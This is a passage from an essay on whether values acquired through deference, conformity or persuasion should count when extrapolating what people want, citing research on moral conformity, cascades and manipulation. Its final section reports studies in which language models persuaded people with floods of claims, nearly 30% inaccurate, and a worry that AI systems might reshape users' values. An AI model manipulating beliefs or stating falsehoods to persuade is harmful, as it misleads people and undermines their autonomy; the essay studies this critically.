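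In *People defer to AI moral advice, but not blindly*, Landes, Francis and Everett (2026) used everyday dilemmas, such as whether to sell a laptop to an uncle for the promised $200 or to an online buyer for $300. In one study, participants first tried out a chatbot instructed to be either helpful or useless. The useless one told someone with lazy teammates to hold daily sessions of interpretive dance. Participants rated it much lower, but its later advice on the dilemma influenced them about as much as the helpful one's.

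In another study, a bare recommendation to take the extra money was about as persuasive as one with sensible reasons. A recommendation with absurd reasons, including that laptops become sentient and resent a low price, pushed people toward the opposite choice. Landes and colleagues conclude that people accept advice if it seems good enough.

*A phenomenon of AI-conformity* (2026), however, found that AI recommendations influenced moral judgments about as much as human social pressure when they came with reasoning, and less when they didn't. Stated trust is also a poor predictor of influence. The University of Kent's *People are wary of AI giving moral advice* describes four studies of over 2,600 people in which participants trusted human moral advisers more than AI ones that gave the same advice. Landes and colleagues' participants also rated human advisers more highly, but both kinds of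 adviser changed their answers equally.

All these experiments recorded answers that people gave soon after reading advice, whereas Ana has lived by her commitment. Still, they are a reason not to assume that her trust in her friend reflects the friend's track record, or that any reasons the friend gave persuaded her.

### Supplying what Ana lacks

Ana is committed to what her friend sees to be right in this case. Her commitment resembles Fred's request for the box that he thought held the diamond. Ana wants to do right by animals, or simply to do right, and she relies on her friend to tell her what that involves. If her friend has seen nothing, an extrapolation that kept the objection at full strength would fail Ana in the same way that giving Fred the wrong box would fail him. Her own attitude is therefore a reason for the procedure to examine why she trusts her friend and whether the friend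 deserves that trust.

The procedure can also give Ana what her friend has and she lacks. If she relied on her friend for facts about sheep, it can supply those facts, and if her friend weighed Ana's values for her, it can show her how her friend did so. Foundational deference is harder to address, since arguments may not move Ana if she has no prior concern for animals. *Moral Understanding as Knowing Right from Wrong*, a later paper by Sliwa, criticizes Hills for overlooking how much first-hand experience matters to moral understanding. If Ana's friend came to care about sheep by raising lambs, the idealized Ana may need to spend time with lambs as well as consider arguments.

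For a constructivist, the friend can be right only about what Ana would value on reflection. Foundational deference is then a bet that Ana would come to care about the value she takes on the friend's word, and extrapolation is a way of finding out whether she would.

On both realist and constructivist views, extrapolation should supply missing understanding rather than delete the value. Likewise, a teacher doesn't rub out a correct theorem because a pupil copied it down without the proof. *Testimony and Moral Understanding* (2013) similarly argues, in reply to Hills, that even if testimony gives people only knowledge, they wouldn't necessarily understand more by ignoring it. *What's Wrong with Moral Deference?* goes further and says that deference seems to be a necessary part of moral education.

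Sliwa does raise a problem for re-examination. People who defer because they distrust their own judgment may be right to stop thinking about the question, since more thinking gives them more chances to rationalize the advice away. If Ana asked her friend because she knew she would always find an excuse to eat lamb, a thousand years of reflection might only help her find a better one. An extrapolation therefore has to give her time, reduce her bias and remind her why she asked. It could also let her keep consulting her friend. Jones and Schroeter (2014) warn that people who trust themselves too much and refuse even limited deference endanger joint deliberation.

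Ana might hear everything and still not see what her friend sees, just as Peter may never learn to spot the subtler kinds of sexism. If she has good evidence that her friend is reliable, she still has a reason to keep the commitment. An extrapolation could reasonably give it less weight to allow for her friend's mistakes, but this would be a discount for unreliability and would apply to Dev too. If he gets such questions right seven times in ten on his own and Ana's friend gets them right nine times in ten, Dev's commitment should lose more weight than Ana's.

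### When the trail ends with someone unreliable

Ana's friend may have taken her view from someone else, who took it from another person. To find out how well placed Ana's trust is, the procedure has to follow the chain until it reaches someone who holds the view for some reason other than another person's word. If that person decided by tossing a coin, the view will be right only half the time, however many honest people pass it along unchanged.

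Even a good source loses value along the way if people garble what they hear. Suppose the source is right with probability *r*, and each of *n* people in turn passes on the verdict correctly with probability *c* and otherwise reverses it. Then the verdict that reaches Ana is right with probability

½ + ½(2*r* − 1)(2*c* − 1)*ⁿ*.

If a source is right 90% of the time and three people each pass the verdict on correctly 95% of the time, Ana hears the right answer about 79% of the time.

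People can also repair a chain by checking what they hear. If Ana's friend first heard the view from a fool, but then read about sheep and would have dropped the view had the evidence gone against it, the procedure can stop at the friend. If she only repeated a slogan, her nine-in-ten record is irrelevant, because it comes from questions she had thought about.

Such a chain can end at an unreliable source, as ChatGPT once was. *ChatGPT's inconsistent moral advice influences users' judgment* reports that it argued both for and against sacrificing one person to save five when the researchers varied only the wording of the question. Someone who asked it once and told a friend the answer would have been passing on a view that depended on the wording, and the friend would have heard only a sincere opinion from a person she trusted. Other chains have no source at all, as when two friends each believe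 that eating animals is wrong because each assumes that the other has worked it out.

If the chain leads back to an unreliable source, Ana's objection loses the support that her friend's word gave it. (If that source planted the view for his own purposes, unreliability may not be the only problem.) Since this undercuts the objection without refuting it, the procedure should treat her as undecided and give her the best arguments on both sides. Some of these may be the arguments behind the slogan, and as Landes and colleagues point out, good reasons from an untrustworthy source are still good reasons. If the arguments for the objection convince Ana, she has her own grounds for it. If they don't, and nobody along the chain had any grounds either, the extrapolated Ana should drop the objection.

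## Should values picked up through fashion or conformity count?

Ben can't name anyone who talked him out of eating meat. His friends gave it up over a couple of years, and at some point he noticed that he had too, and that he thought eating it was wrong. He may suspect that his friends could as easily have taken up hunting, and that he would have gone along. He can't check this, because he can't rerun those years. Experimenters can get around the problem by starting several copies of a small society from the same point and seeing whether they turn out the same.

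### One society, several histories

In the best-known experiment of this kind, Salganik, Dodds and Watts (2006, *Experimental Study of Inequality and Unpredictability in an Artificial Cultural Market*) offered 14,341 people, mostly teenagers and young adults, free downloads of 48 pop songs by unknown bands. A fifth saw only the band and song names. The rest each entered one of eight "worlds", where they also saw how often earlier visitors to that world had downloaded each song. Every count started at zero. The researchers ran the experiment twice, with about 700 people in each world each time. In the second run they listed the songs in order of popularity, which made other people's choices harder to overlook.

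In every world, the hits were bigger and the flops were worse than among people who chose alone. Which songs became hits also varied between worlds, and varied more in the second run. Salganik and colleagues measured a song's quality by its popularity among the people who chose alone. The best songs seldom did badly and the worst seldom did well, but the songs in between could end up at almost any rank.

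Macy, Deri and colleagues (2019) applied the same method to politics in *Opinion cascades and the unpredictability of partisan polarization*, which reports two experiments with 4,581 American Democrats and Republicans. In the first, 2,271 people agreed or disagreed with up to 20 statements about unfamiliar issues. In eight of the ten worlds, they could see which party's supporters had been more likely to agree so far. In the other two worlds, they couldn't see this, and the parties did not differ significantly on any issue.

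In the eight worlds with social influence, the parties often diverged, and unrelated issues clustered into what looked like ideologies. In one world, most Republicans agreed with the statements on great books, obedience and gas engines, while most Democrats agreed with those on robot lawyers, licensed jurors and group loyalty. But on 13 of the 20 issues, the party that was more likely to agree in one world was less likely to agree in another. The party split among the first ten people predicted the split among everyone after them fairly well, with a correlation of 0.67. The split in the worlds without influence was a weaker predictor, with a correlation that Macy and colleagues give as 0.18 in one place and 0.43 in another.

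The researchers picked issues on which people had few settled opinions, so the result doesn't show that the parties could have swapped sides on abortion. Clicking "agree" is also much easier than giving up meat. But people often have no settled opinion about a new moral cause when they first encounter it, and this may have been true of Ben's friends when the first of them stopped eating meat.

The second experiment gives more reason to hope that reflection can undo such accidents. Before giving their own opinion, 2,310 people had to choose an explanation for their party's position and predict which party would agree more, with a chance of winning $100. Macy and colleagues expected this to strengthen social influence, but it weakened it. The split in the worlds without influence now predicted the outcome better (0.69) than the first ten people did (0.42). The researchers' best guess is that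 the extra tasks drew attention to what the statements were about. If a minute of such attention makes early accidents matter less, years of it might make them matter much less, although nobody has tested that.

### Do crowds correct their mistakes?

The music experiment stopped after a few months, so it doesn't show whether undeserved hits would have lasted. The sociologist van de Rijt (2019), in *Self-Correcting Dynamics in Social Influence Processes*, argues that they usually don't. He imagines a choice in which only 15% of people would pick option A if they chose alone, but 95% of the first group happen to pick it. If people who see A's share so far pick A at a rate halfway between that share and 15%, the second group picks it 55% of the time. If the groups are equally large, A's visible share falls to 75%, so the third group picks A 45% of the time, and its share keeps falling towards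 15%. A's early lead lasts only if seeing a majority for A leads at least as large a share of the next people to choose it.

Van de Rijt reanalyzed six earlier experiments, including the music study, and found that the better option was gaining ground in all of them. He then ran a longer experiment, and the better option won every time. But Gelastopoulos, Analytis and colleagues, in *The marginal majority effect*, found that an option can suddenly become more attractive when it overtakes its rival, and that a large enough jump can keep the worse option in front. Macy and colleagues also looked for self-correction and found none. Their display showed only which party was ahead, so a few dissenters could not make the lead look smaller.

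Ben's circle may be worse at correcting itself than any of these crowds. Van de Rijt limits his claim to cases where nobody punishes dissenters and everyone can see the unpopular option. He also cites Solomon Asch's experiments from the 1950s, in which people had to say which of three lines matched a fourth. People went along with a wrong answer 37% of the time when everyone else in the room gave it, but 9% of the time when one other person gave the right answer. So if Ben's friends dropped the two members who argued back, they may have removed the dissent that would have corrected a mistake.

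### Conforming about right and wrong

Psychologists have adapted Asch's method to moral questions. In *Online Moral Conformity*, Paruzel-Czachura, Wojciechowska and Bostyn (2023) put moral dilemmas to 120 adults over video calls. Some answered alone, while others answered after hearing four actors who posed as participants. On eight of the dilemmas, the actors all gave the answer that most people had rejected in earlier studies. For example, 5% of those who answered alone would interrupt a woman's life-saving dialysis to spare two other patients from nausea, compared with 23% of those who had heard the actors. Nobody who answered alone would kill a healthy patient to give his organs to five others, but 15% of those who had heard the actors would.

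The answers moved towards the actors' on all eight dilemmas, by 8 to 18 percentage points, and the change was statistically significant on four. Most people therefore gave the answer they would have given anyway.

In *Moral conformity in a digital world*, Bocian, Gonidis and Everett (2024) report a much larger effect. They asked 103 Polish students, in private, whether the people in 20 short stories were mainly good or mainly bad. One story was about a woman who spanks her child with a spatula for getting bad grades. Two weeks later, each student answered again in a room with three actors, who always gave the opposite of the student's first answer. The students switched 43% of the time. They switched less often on stories about harming others (32%) than on stories about unfairness (52%).

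The 43% probably overstates conformity. The actors always took the opposite side, so any change of mind counted as conformity, and the study had no control group to show how often students would have switched anyway. Bocian and colleagues also chose stories of mild wrongs, about which many people could be undecided. The smaller shifts in the video calls are better evidence because they come from a comparison with people who answered alone.

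Neither study shows whether anyone's values changed. Paruzel-Czachura and colleagues point out that their participants might have taken the actors' agreement as evidence about what was right, or might have privately disagreed and given in to pressure. An extrapolation should treat these two cases differently.

### When it is reasonable to follow the crowd

People who follow others because they think the others know something can all be wrong, even if each of them reasons perfectly. Bikhchandani, Hirshleifer and Welch (1992) explained fads this way in *A Theory of Fads, Fashion, Custom, and Cultural Change as Informational Cascades*. An informational cascade begins when it becomes rational for people to copy earlier choices whatever their own evidence suggests.

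Suppose Ben's friends are choosing between A and B, one of which is right. Each friend has a private impression that is right two times in three. They choose one at a time and see the earlier choices, but not the impressions behind them. Anyone who finds the evidence evenly balanced tosses a coin.

1. The first friend follows her impression, so her choice reveals what it was.
2. The second friend makes the same choice if his impression agrees with hers. If it doesn't, the two impressions cancel out and he tosses a coin.
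3. Suppose both chose A. The first choice favours A by two to one. The second friend would choose A with probability 5/6 if A is right (2/3, plus half of 1/3) and 2/3 if A is wrong (1/3, plus half of 2/3), so his choice favours A by five to four. Together, the two choices favour A by five to two.
4. The third friend's own impression can favour B by only two to one. This isn't enough to outweigh the earlier choices, so she picks A whatever she thinks.
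5. The fourth friend knows this, so the third friend's choice tells him nothing. He is in the same position as she was and also picks A, and so does everyone after him.

If the first two friends choose differently, their impressions cancel out and the third friend starts afresh. Suppose A is right. The first two both choose A with probability 2/3 × 5/6 = 5/9, and both choose B with probability 1/3 × 2/3 = 2/9. In the remaining 2/9 of cases, the process starts again. So the herd eventually settles on the wrong option with probability (2/9) ÷ (5/9 + 2/9) = 2/7, or about 29%.

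The herd does hardly better than one person deciding alone, who is wrong 33% of the time. If 101 people voted on their private impressions instead, the majority would almost never be wrong. The herd uses almost none of what its members know, because after the first few people, nobody's choice reveals their private impression.

For Ben, then, the size of the crowd may count for very little. If a thousand people have joined the cascade, their agreement still favours A by only five to two, whereas a single person's honest impression would favour it by two to one. Anyone who treats their agreement as a thousand separate judgments is badly overconfident. But five to two is still some evidence, so deleting a value because it came from a cascade would also be an overreaction.

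Real people don't follow the theory very closely. In laboratory versions, people draw a ball from one of two urns and guess which urn it came from after hearing earlier guesses. Van de Rijt found that participants trusted their own draws too much for a bad cascade to last. Neill points out that the model clearly suits such experiments because one answer is objectively correct. A realist can apply the model to eating animals in the same way. For a constructivist, the right answer for Ben is whatever he would accept on reflection, so his friends' choices are evidence of that answer only if his friends are enough like him.

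Chituc and Sinnott-Armstrong (2020), in *Moral conformity and its philosophical lessons*, hold that people often seem to conform in their moral judgments in order to get things right, but that conforming makes those judgments unreliable. The cascade shows how both can be true. An extrapolation can solve this problem without a discount, by giving Ben the view each of his friends privately held before hearing from the others. If most of them were already uneasy about meat, their agreement is much stronger evidence than it seemed. If two people were uneasy and ten copied them, Ben can ignore the crowd and think about animals.

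### Would Ben still want it if his friends didn't?

People also conform to get along with others, which is easy to mistake for a change of values. The philosopher Cristina Bicchieri, in *The Grammar of Society* (2006), describes social norms as resting on conditional preferences, meaning that people want to follow a rule provided that enough others follow it and expect them to follow it too. The economist Timur Kuran, in *Private Truths, Public Lies* (1995), describes people who publicly claim to want what they privately don't, because honesty would do them too much harm.

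Ben's vegetarianism could fit either description, or it could be a real change of value. If his values have really changed, he will go on refusing meat after his friends return to it. If he has a conditional preference, he will refuse meat for as long as they do, perhaps even when nobody can see him, and then start eating it again. If he is only pretending, he already eats meat when nobody can see him.

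An extrapolation should include a conditional preference along with its condition. There is nothing wrong with wanting something only if others do it too. Most people want to drive on the left only where everyone else does, and many would give up their guns only if their neighbours did. Dropping the condition would make Ben a vegetarian even if his friends weren't, which he never wanted, while dropping the whole preference would leave out how much he likes sharing their way of life.

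The problem is harder if all of Ben's friends have the same conditional preference. Each is happy to avoid meat while the others do, and each would be happy to eat it if the others did. Either arrangement would last, and if asked separately what they want, they would each choose the one they are already in. Halving the weight of everyone's preference makes no difference, because each preference still favors the same arrangement. The procedure would have to involve asking them together which arrangement they would choose, and then anyone who cares about animals for their own sake could decide the outcome.

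Conditional motives also keep people doing what their society already accepts. The blog post *Be More Moral, Less Conformist* quotes the philosopher Michael Huemer's claim that Thomas Jefferson "couldn't give up" his slaves largely because the people around him kept slaves and accepted the practice. Anyone who discounts Ben's refusal to eat meat as conformity also has to ask how many people eat meat out of conformity.

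False public agreement needs no discount, because the person doesn't hold the value, but an extrapolation based on what people say would include it anyway. Suppose that ten vegetarian friends all secretly want to eat meat again. The first will order a steak whatever the others do, the second will if one other person has, the third if two have, and so on, until all ten have ordered steak. But if the second friend is slightly more timid and waits for two others, only the first orders one, and the group still looks almost entirely vegetarian. Kuran used thresholds of this kind to explain why the revolutions of 1989 in Eastern Europe surprised nearly everyone.

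For *Misperceived Social Norms* (2020), Leonardo Bursztyn, Alessandra González and David Yanagizawa-Drott surveyed about 500 young married men in Riyadh, Saudi Arabia. In private, 87% agreed that women should be allowed to work outside the home, but about three quarters underestimated how many of the others in their session agreed. The researchers told a random half of the men the true figure. Of these men, 32% signed their wives up for a job-matching service, compared with 23% of the others. A few months later, the wives of the men who were told the figure were also more likely to have applied and interviewed for a job outside the home.

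The correction changed the men's view of their neighbours. It gave them no argument about women's work, which most of them already supported. Such a mistake can persist without anyone lying, as long as people say nothing. Extrapolating from how these families lived would have led to the conclusion that most of the men opposed women working. Telling the men what their neighbours thought before extrapolating would have brought the result much closer to what they valued.

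The conformity experiments suggest that people often partly pretend to agree and partly change their minds. According to *A Systematic Review of Research on Conformity*, majority pressure on matters people care little about often produces superficial, temporary changes, and early findings suggest that people conform less when their values are at stake. But in *The influence of observers on children's conformity in moral judgment behavior*, children rated kind acts lower after three adults called the acts "not okay", even when the adults were in a separate space and couldn't see the ratings. The children shifted further when onlookers could hear them, so some of the change was probably pretence.

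### Values that drift

Even if Ben's change is real, and so is everyone else's, the economist Robin Hanson thinks something may still be wrong with it. In *Beware Cultural Drift* (2024) and related essays, he compares cultures to species. A species stays suited to its surroundings if its members vary, the badly suited ones die out, and random change is slow enough for selection to keep up. Hanson argues that human cultures once met similar conditions. There were thousands of them, and those with harmful customs starved, lost wars or copied their neighbours.

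Hanson thinks these conditions have broken down for values. Trade and mass media have merged many cultures into a few large ones, so there is less variety. Peace and wealth allow a society to survive with values that would once have ruined it. Values also change faster, partly because people win admiration by leading the change, as in Storr's status games. Hanson makes an exception for technology and business methods, because firms can try different ones and competition eliminates the failures, whereas a whole society shares its basic norms, so no one compares them with alternatives. His main example of the result is falling birth rates.

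If this is right, Ben's objection to meat may have spread because admired people held it, without passing any test. But Hanson's test is whether a value helps a culture last, and plenty of ugly values pass it. A taste for conquest, for example, helped many empires last. His argument gives us a reason to worry about new values if we care about our culture's survival, or if survival is a sign that a value is good for people in other ways. Some reforms that most people now welcome also spread because admired people supported them.

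The usual defense of conformity is that inherited culture contains tested knowledge that no individual could work out. Joseph Henrich's example, in *The Secret of Our Success* (2015), is bitter manioc, a root that contains cyanide. People in the Colombian Amazon stay healthy by preparing it the way everyone around them does, which means scraping, grating and washing it, then leaving it for days. They can't explain what most of the steps are for, and a cook who skipped the ones that seemed pointless would notice nothing wrong at first, because the poison builds up over years.

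This is a strong objection to discounting everything people pick up by conforming. It also fits Hanson's argument, which is aimed at recent values and would, if anything, give more weight to old ones. But a value's age is evidence that it is right only if the process that preserved it tended to weed out wrong values. Eating the wrong manioc harms the people who eat it, so their customs had a chance to improve. Eating sheep harms the sheep, which have no influence on whether a human culture survives. The fact that people have eaten lamb for centuries is therefore good evidence that lamb is nourishing, but almost no evidence about whether eating it is wrong.

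### The rerun test

The parallel-world experiments suggest a more direct way to find out which of a person's values depend on the company they happened to keep. Suppose we could run Ben's life a hundred times, changing only his friends, teachers and neighbours. The rerun test keeps the values he holds in most of these lives and discounts the rest. If he values honesty in 95 lives and objects to eating meat in 30, the test discounts honesty slightly and the objection heavily.

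The test is attractive because nobody has to decide beforehand which influences are suspicious, and because it applies to old habits as well as new opinions. Ben's liking for Sunday lamb might also do poorly if some of the reruns put him among Hindu or Jain vegetarians. But the result depends on which reruns are allowed. Far more of his values will look robust across a hundred circles of friends in one city than across a hundred countries, and the test gives no reason to prefer one range to the other.

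The test also discounts values that hardly anyone would want to discount. If Ben has a wife, he would have loved someone else in most of the other lives. He would also have loved a different town, and might have had different children or none. An AI system that applied a strict rerun test would give his family little weight in working out what he wants.

The test's defenders could say that a more general value recurs, such as loving one's family, whoever they are. But then Ben's vegetarianism could pass too, because a wish to share his friends' moral concerns may also recur in every life. A better fix is to limit the test to values that a person thinks others should share. Ben can love his wife without thinking that strangers should love her too. But if he thinks eating animals is wrong, he thinks it would be wrong even if he had never met his friends, so it is fair to ask why so many other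 versions of him don't agree.

A value can be rare because it depends on a whim or because it depends on uncommon knowledge, and the strict test treats both the same way. Suppose Ben changed his mind about meat because of the friend who had worked on a farm. He meets her in only a few of the hundred lives, so the objection to meat seldom recurs, but those may be the lives in which he knows most about pigs. The strict test also favours any bias that people have wherever they grow up, such as partiality towards their own group.

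This problem becomes smaller if the procedure compares the hundred Bens *after* extrapolating them. Each would then hear from the farm worker, learn what his friends privately thought and have years to consider it. If nearly all of them came to agree, it would no longer matter whom the actual Ben had met. If 60 objected to meat and 40 didn't, Ben's extrapolated wishes would have what Yudkowsky calls spread, and Yudkowsky's proposal would give them less weight and try to leave the options open. The same would apply whichever side the actual Ben was on, so he couldn't dismiss his objection as an accident and then treat his appetite for lamb as decisive.

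## When does persuasion spoil the value it produces?

Clara would do badly on the rerun test because she hears the speaker in few of her possible lives. A woman who gave up lamb because of a book she happened to find on a train would also do badly. Clara's case bothers people because of what the speaker did to her.

Philosophers and AI researchers have proposed several ways to tell persuasion that spoils a value from persuasion that doesn't. Two further cases help test them. In one, a man who thinks of himself as an altruist learns that a novel regularly turns its readers into egoists, and that it would do the same to him. The novel contains no falsehoods or errors of logic. In the other, a couple bring up their daughter to be kind, with stories, praise and some scolding, years before she could judge an argument for kindness. Most people would probably approve of how the daughter became kind,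 feel uneasy about Clara's evening, and not know what to think about the novel.

### Would it have worked for any message?

One proposal is that a method of persuasion is suspect if it would have worked whatever its message. Suppose the speaker could have used the same voice, lighting and pauses to convince Clara that sheep are there to be eaten. Then nothing about sheep explains why she changed her mind. The problem comes in degrees. If he had a 60% chance of persuading her to accept vegetarianism and would have had a 20% chance of persuading her to accept the opposite view, his manner alone might account for about a third of his success, and what he said for the rest.

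Even then, his message may have worked only because Clara was already fond of animals. A demagogue who flatters his audience's prejudices also depends on his message, since the same tricks would fail if he told the audience to love its enemies. So the demagogue passes the test, which seems wrong.

The test gets the other two cases nearly backwards. The novel passes because nobody could turn its readers into saints by changing its message while keeping its plot and characters. The daughter's upbringing fails because the same stories, praise and scolding could have made her a fierce nationalist.

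For a realist, being persuaded of a value by a speaker who can argue either side equally convincingly is no evidence that the value is correct. The same is true of learning it from a community that would have taught it regardless. A constructivist needs a different objection to a method of persuasion that works for any message.

### Bypassing reason, or misusing it

Accounts of extrapolated volition use Clara's own higher-level standards to separate valid arguments from those that merely change her mind. If she thinks tone of voice shouldn't settle a moral question, the procedure can ignore the speaker's tone and let her weigh what the speaker told her about farms.

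The altruist's standards help him less, because they rule out lies, threats and fallacies, and the novel has none. He could add a rule against reading anything that would make him an egoist, but a bigot could adopt the same sort of rule to avoid meeting the people he despises. The daughter had no such standards when her parents began to influence her, and the ones she has now came largely from them.

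Theories of manipulation are meant to explain what goes wrong without relying on each person's own standards. One common view is that manipulators bypass reason, for example by flashing a hidden image on a screen. This doesn't fit Clara very well, because she listened, understood, and could have objected. The speech also stirred her feelings, but feelings can be a way of noticing reasons. Someone who hears a description of a slaughterhouse and feels nothing may have understood less than she did.

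Other theories concern the misuse of reason rather than its absence. The philosopher Robert Noggle argued in 1996 that manipulating people means trying to make their beliefs, desires or emotions fall short of the ideals the manipulator thinks apply to them. A speaker who believes that horror is the right response to factory farming therefore doesn't manipulate Clara by horrifying her, though a cynic who gave the same speech would. Moti Gorin added in 2014 that people can manipulate others even with good arguments, if they don't care whether the arguments are good.

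These accounts seem right about when to blame a speaker, but they are awkward for an extrapolation, because Clara could be in the same state of mind after the sincere speech and after the cynical one. The cynic's motives are mainly a reason to check what he left out. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (2026), which reports nine experiments with 10,101 people, distinguishes harm in the process, measured by how often an AI system uses manipulative cues, from harm in the outcome, measured by how far people's beliefs or behaviour change compared with a baseline. An extrapolation only has to correct for tricks that worked, so it can ignore any that a speaker tried on someone whom the plain facts had already convinced.

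The daughter's parents did bypass her reason, if only because she had so little of it to engage. Lopez (2013), in *The Nature of Indoctrination and Its Role in a Proper Education*, argues that indoctrination is at least as much about values as about beliefs, and that successful indoctrination shapes how people will approach evidence before they encounter any. In his view, it harms people when it stops them from expressing themselves authentically, so the harm depends on which values they already had. But he also thinks institutional education needs indoctrination, because children have to be brought into a shared system of values before they can take part in one. If Lopez is even partly right, bypassing reason isn't enough to spoil a value.

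### Brainwashed Beth

Alfred Mele's best-known example, from *Autonomous Agents* (1995), is about two philosophers. Ann works extremely hard because she values philosophy above everything else, and she developed that value on her own. Beth is as talented but has other interests and works shorter hours. Their dean wants more from Beth, so he hires brainwashers who study Ann and give Beth the same values overnight, without her knowledge. Beth is now as devoted as Ann, and if she reflects on her devotion, she endorses it, just as Ann does.

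Mele concludes that Ann is autonomous in this respect and Beth isn't, so autonomy must depend partly on history. In his view, Beth isn't autonomous because the brainwashers bypassed her capacities to control her own mental life, she hadn't arranged for them to do so, and she can't now shed the values they gave her.

Clara's value meets Mele's conditions. She was thinking clearly during the speech, and she could have changed her mind in the month since. The altruist would also be thinking clearly as he read the novel, so the conditions don't explain why he hesitates to open it. A small child has hardly any capacities for self-control to bypass, so the conditions allow the influence of kind parents, but also that of parents in a sect.

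Mele is also asking whether Beth governs her own life, whereas we extrapolate her values to decide what to do for her now. If the brainwashers came last night, we should surely start from Beth as she was yesterday, when she liked philosophy and went home at five. If they came thirty years ago, she may have written ten books since, married a colleague and lost touch with whatever she used to do in the evenings. Restoring her earlier values would then be a second brainwashing. Her devotion came from brainwashing in both cases, so its origin alone can't determine how much weight it gets.

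### Who was steering?

In *4. Risks from causing illegitimate value change (performative predictors)*, Nora Ammann counts a change in someone's values as illegitimate if something significantly impedes their ability to determine it for themselves and to correct its course. A man who suspects he's missing something in jazz and listens for weeks until he loves it is directing the change in his values, while a woman whose cult uses drugs and psychological pressure to make its members love jazz isn't. Someone whose video recommendations gradually fill up with jazz falls between the two.

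Recommendation systems are Ammann's main example. A company that predicts what people will watch can improve its predictions by learning more about them or by making them easier to predict. She worries that AI assistants could also make people more predictable, for instance by narrowing someone's tastes until he always orders burger and fries. One commenter objects that most recommendation systems only try to get the next click, which can leave people less predictable. The commenter is more worried about systems trained to achieve long-term results, because changing what people want may be an effective way to get those results, even if the designers mean well.

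Clara's evening is a middling case for Ammann's test. She chose to go and could have left, but she hadn't set out to reconsider meat, and during the speech she did little to direct the change in her views. The month afterwards matters more. She took charge of the change if she read around, argued with a sheep farmer and tried a few dinners without lamb, but not if the speaker's followers phoned her every night and told her to avoid her old friends.

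The test works well for upbringing, at least if it allows for change over time. A two-year-old has no control over her upbringing, but good parents give her more as she grows, while parents in a sect don't. The test works less well for the novel, because the altruist can stop reading on any page but wants to stop less with each one.

If a change in someone's values counts only when they directed it, some good changes fail the test. Many people become more patient because they had a child they hadn't planned, or more generous after a bereavement, without directing the change. The same is true of someone who takes a wrong turning, sees a slaughterhouse and never eats meat again. But a man who methodically hardens himself to suffering because he wants a job that requires it would pass, since he is in full control throughout.

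The commenter instead suggests judging what an AI system does to someone by the values that person would have had without it. This rules out the worst results, since the system can't make its own actions look good by changing the person's values. The commenter admits that it also blocks every improvement the system could have brought about. Without the speaker, Clara would eat lamb and never have thought about it, so by the values she would have had then, even an accurate film about farms would be an intrusion.

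None of these tests gets all three cases right, but an extrapolation may not need one that does. It can look for damage the persuasion left. The speaker may have given Clara false beliefs, kept the other side's arguments from her, or made her afraid to reconsider. The extrapolation can correct the beliefs, supply the arguments and remove the fear, whether or not he counts as a manipulator. If none of this changes her mind, the remaining worry is that he altered her sense of what is convincing, and the tests don't detect that well.

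### What conversations with AI change

AI systems can talk to millions of people at once, while Clara's speaker can fill only one hall a night, and researchers can vary how the systems argue. *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) reports three experiments with 76,977 British adults, in which 19 language models argued for assigned positions on 707 political issues. People rated their agreement from 0 to 100 before and after.

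The most persuasive instruction was to pack the conversation with facts and evidence, which moved people 27% further than just telling the model to be persuasive. Storytelling and appeals to people's own moral values were less effective, and tailoring the argument to the individual added only about half a point. Training a model for persuasiveness could add much more.

The models' claims were often wrong, though. A 2025 version of GPT-4o made accurate claims 62% of the time when its instructions stressed information, compared with 78% otherwise. Under the most persuasive combination of methods, nearly 30% of the claims were inaccurate. Apparently the models ran out of true claims and went on to make false ones. The false claims don't seem to explain why the models were persuasive, because telling a model to make things up didn't make it more convincing.

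Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026), in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, then compared AI with skilled people, including four world champion debaters who had chosen the issues and prepared for them. AI moved opinions 4.6 points further than the elite debaters. Its advantage over debaters who had since been coached disappeared when the researchers limited it to human typing speed and message length. These limits cut its checkable claims from about 37 per conversation to 12. The total number of claims predicted persuasion better than the number of accurate claims did, and people could hardly tell which persuaders were making things up.

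Unlike Clara's case, this one involves no voice or pauses, and the persuasion looks like reasoning, with evidence on every line. But the same systems could argue for positions on either side of politics, so they do badly on the test of whether a method works for any message. They also don't obviously bypass reason, though they present more evidence than a reader can check.

All this concerns opinions about policy. Someone can change her mind about a tax because she has new beliefs about what it will do, even if she still cares about the same things. Teng, Zhong and colleagues (2026) came closer to measuring values in *Brief chatbot interactions produce lasting changes in human moral values*. They asked 53 people in Hong Kong to rate how immoral various acts were, such as a manager promoting a relative who does poor work. A chatbot then tried to lower the high ratings and raise the low ones.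 The ratings moved in the intended direction, though participants found the chatbot no more convincing than a neutral one that hadn't discussed morality.

That study is small. Extreme ratings also tend to drift towards the middle when people rate the same thing twice, though Teng and colleagues report that further analyses ruled this out as the explanation. Despite the title, they measured verdicts on particular stories. A chatbot could make the manager seem less bad by suggesting that nobody else wanted the job, without changing anyone's view of nepotism.

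*Deflecting the Value Compass* (Rahman, Sadek and Desai, 2026) tested whether talking to an AI model shifts people's values. In the study, 200 Americans advised strangers with real dilemmas, such as whether to take a better job in another city when one's partner likes the current city. Before writing their advice, some discussed the dilemma with ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini, which had been instructed to help them think without recommending anything. Others read a fixed AI-written text about the same considerations. Everyone then rated how closely they resembled people with various values. Those who had talked to a model gave more weight to personal values, especially achievement and power, relative to social ones. Their opinion of the model didn't predict how much their values shifted. The conversations took about four minutes longer than the reading, so the extra thinking time may explain some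 of the change.

A conversation can also change how people reflect. In *General Intellectual Humility Is Malleable Through AI-Mediated Reflective Dialogue* (2026), 400 people took part in an experiment in which reflective dialogue with an AI system made people more intellectually humble. The effects in these studies lasted for very different lengths of time:

| Study | What people rated | Shift straight afterwards | What remained |
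|---|---|---|---|
| Hackenburg and colleagues, 2025 | Agreement with policies (0–100) | 9.4 points on average | 36–42% after a month, for GPT-4o |
| Hackenburg and colleagues, 2026 | Agreement with policies (0–100) | 12.9 points | 1.9 points after 5 to 10 months |
| Teng and colleagues | Immorality of acts (9-point scale) | Up 1.25 or down 0.50 | Up 1.48 or down 0.67 after two weeks |
| Rahman and colleagues | Personal over social values | 0.31 to 0.43 points | Nothing detectable by the next task |
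| *General Intellectual Humility* | Intellectual humility | 0.19 points | 0.19 points after two weeks |

The one experiment that measured broad values found a change that disappeared within an hour. Nobody in these studies is known to have formed a commitment like Clara's, which she has lived by for at least a month. The closest outcome is giving money. In 2026 Hackenburg and colleagues let people donate any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children, and Claude raised donations by about 21 pence per person, compared with 7 pence for professional fundraisers. Four and a half months later, neither had a detectable effect on a new donation.

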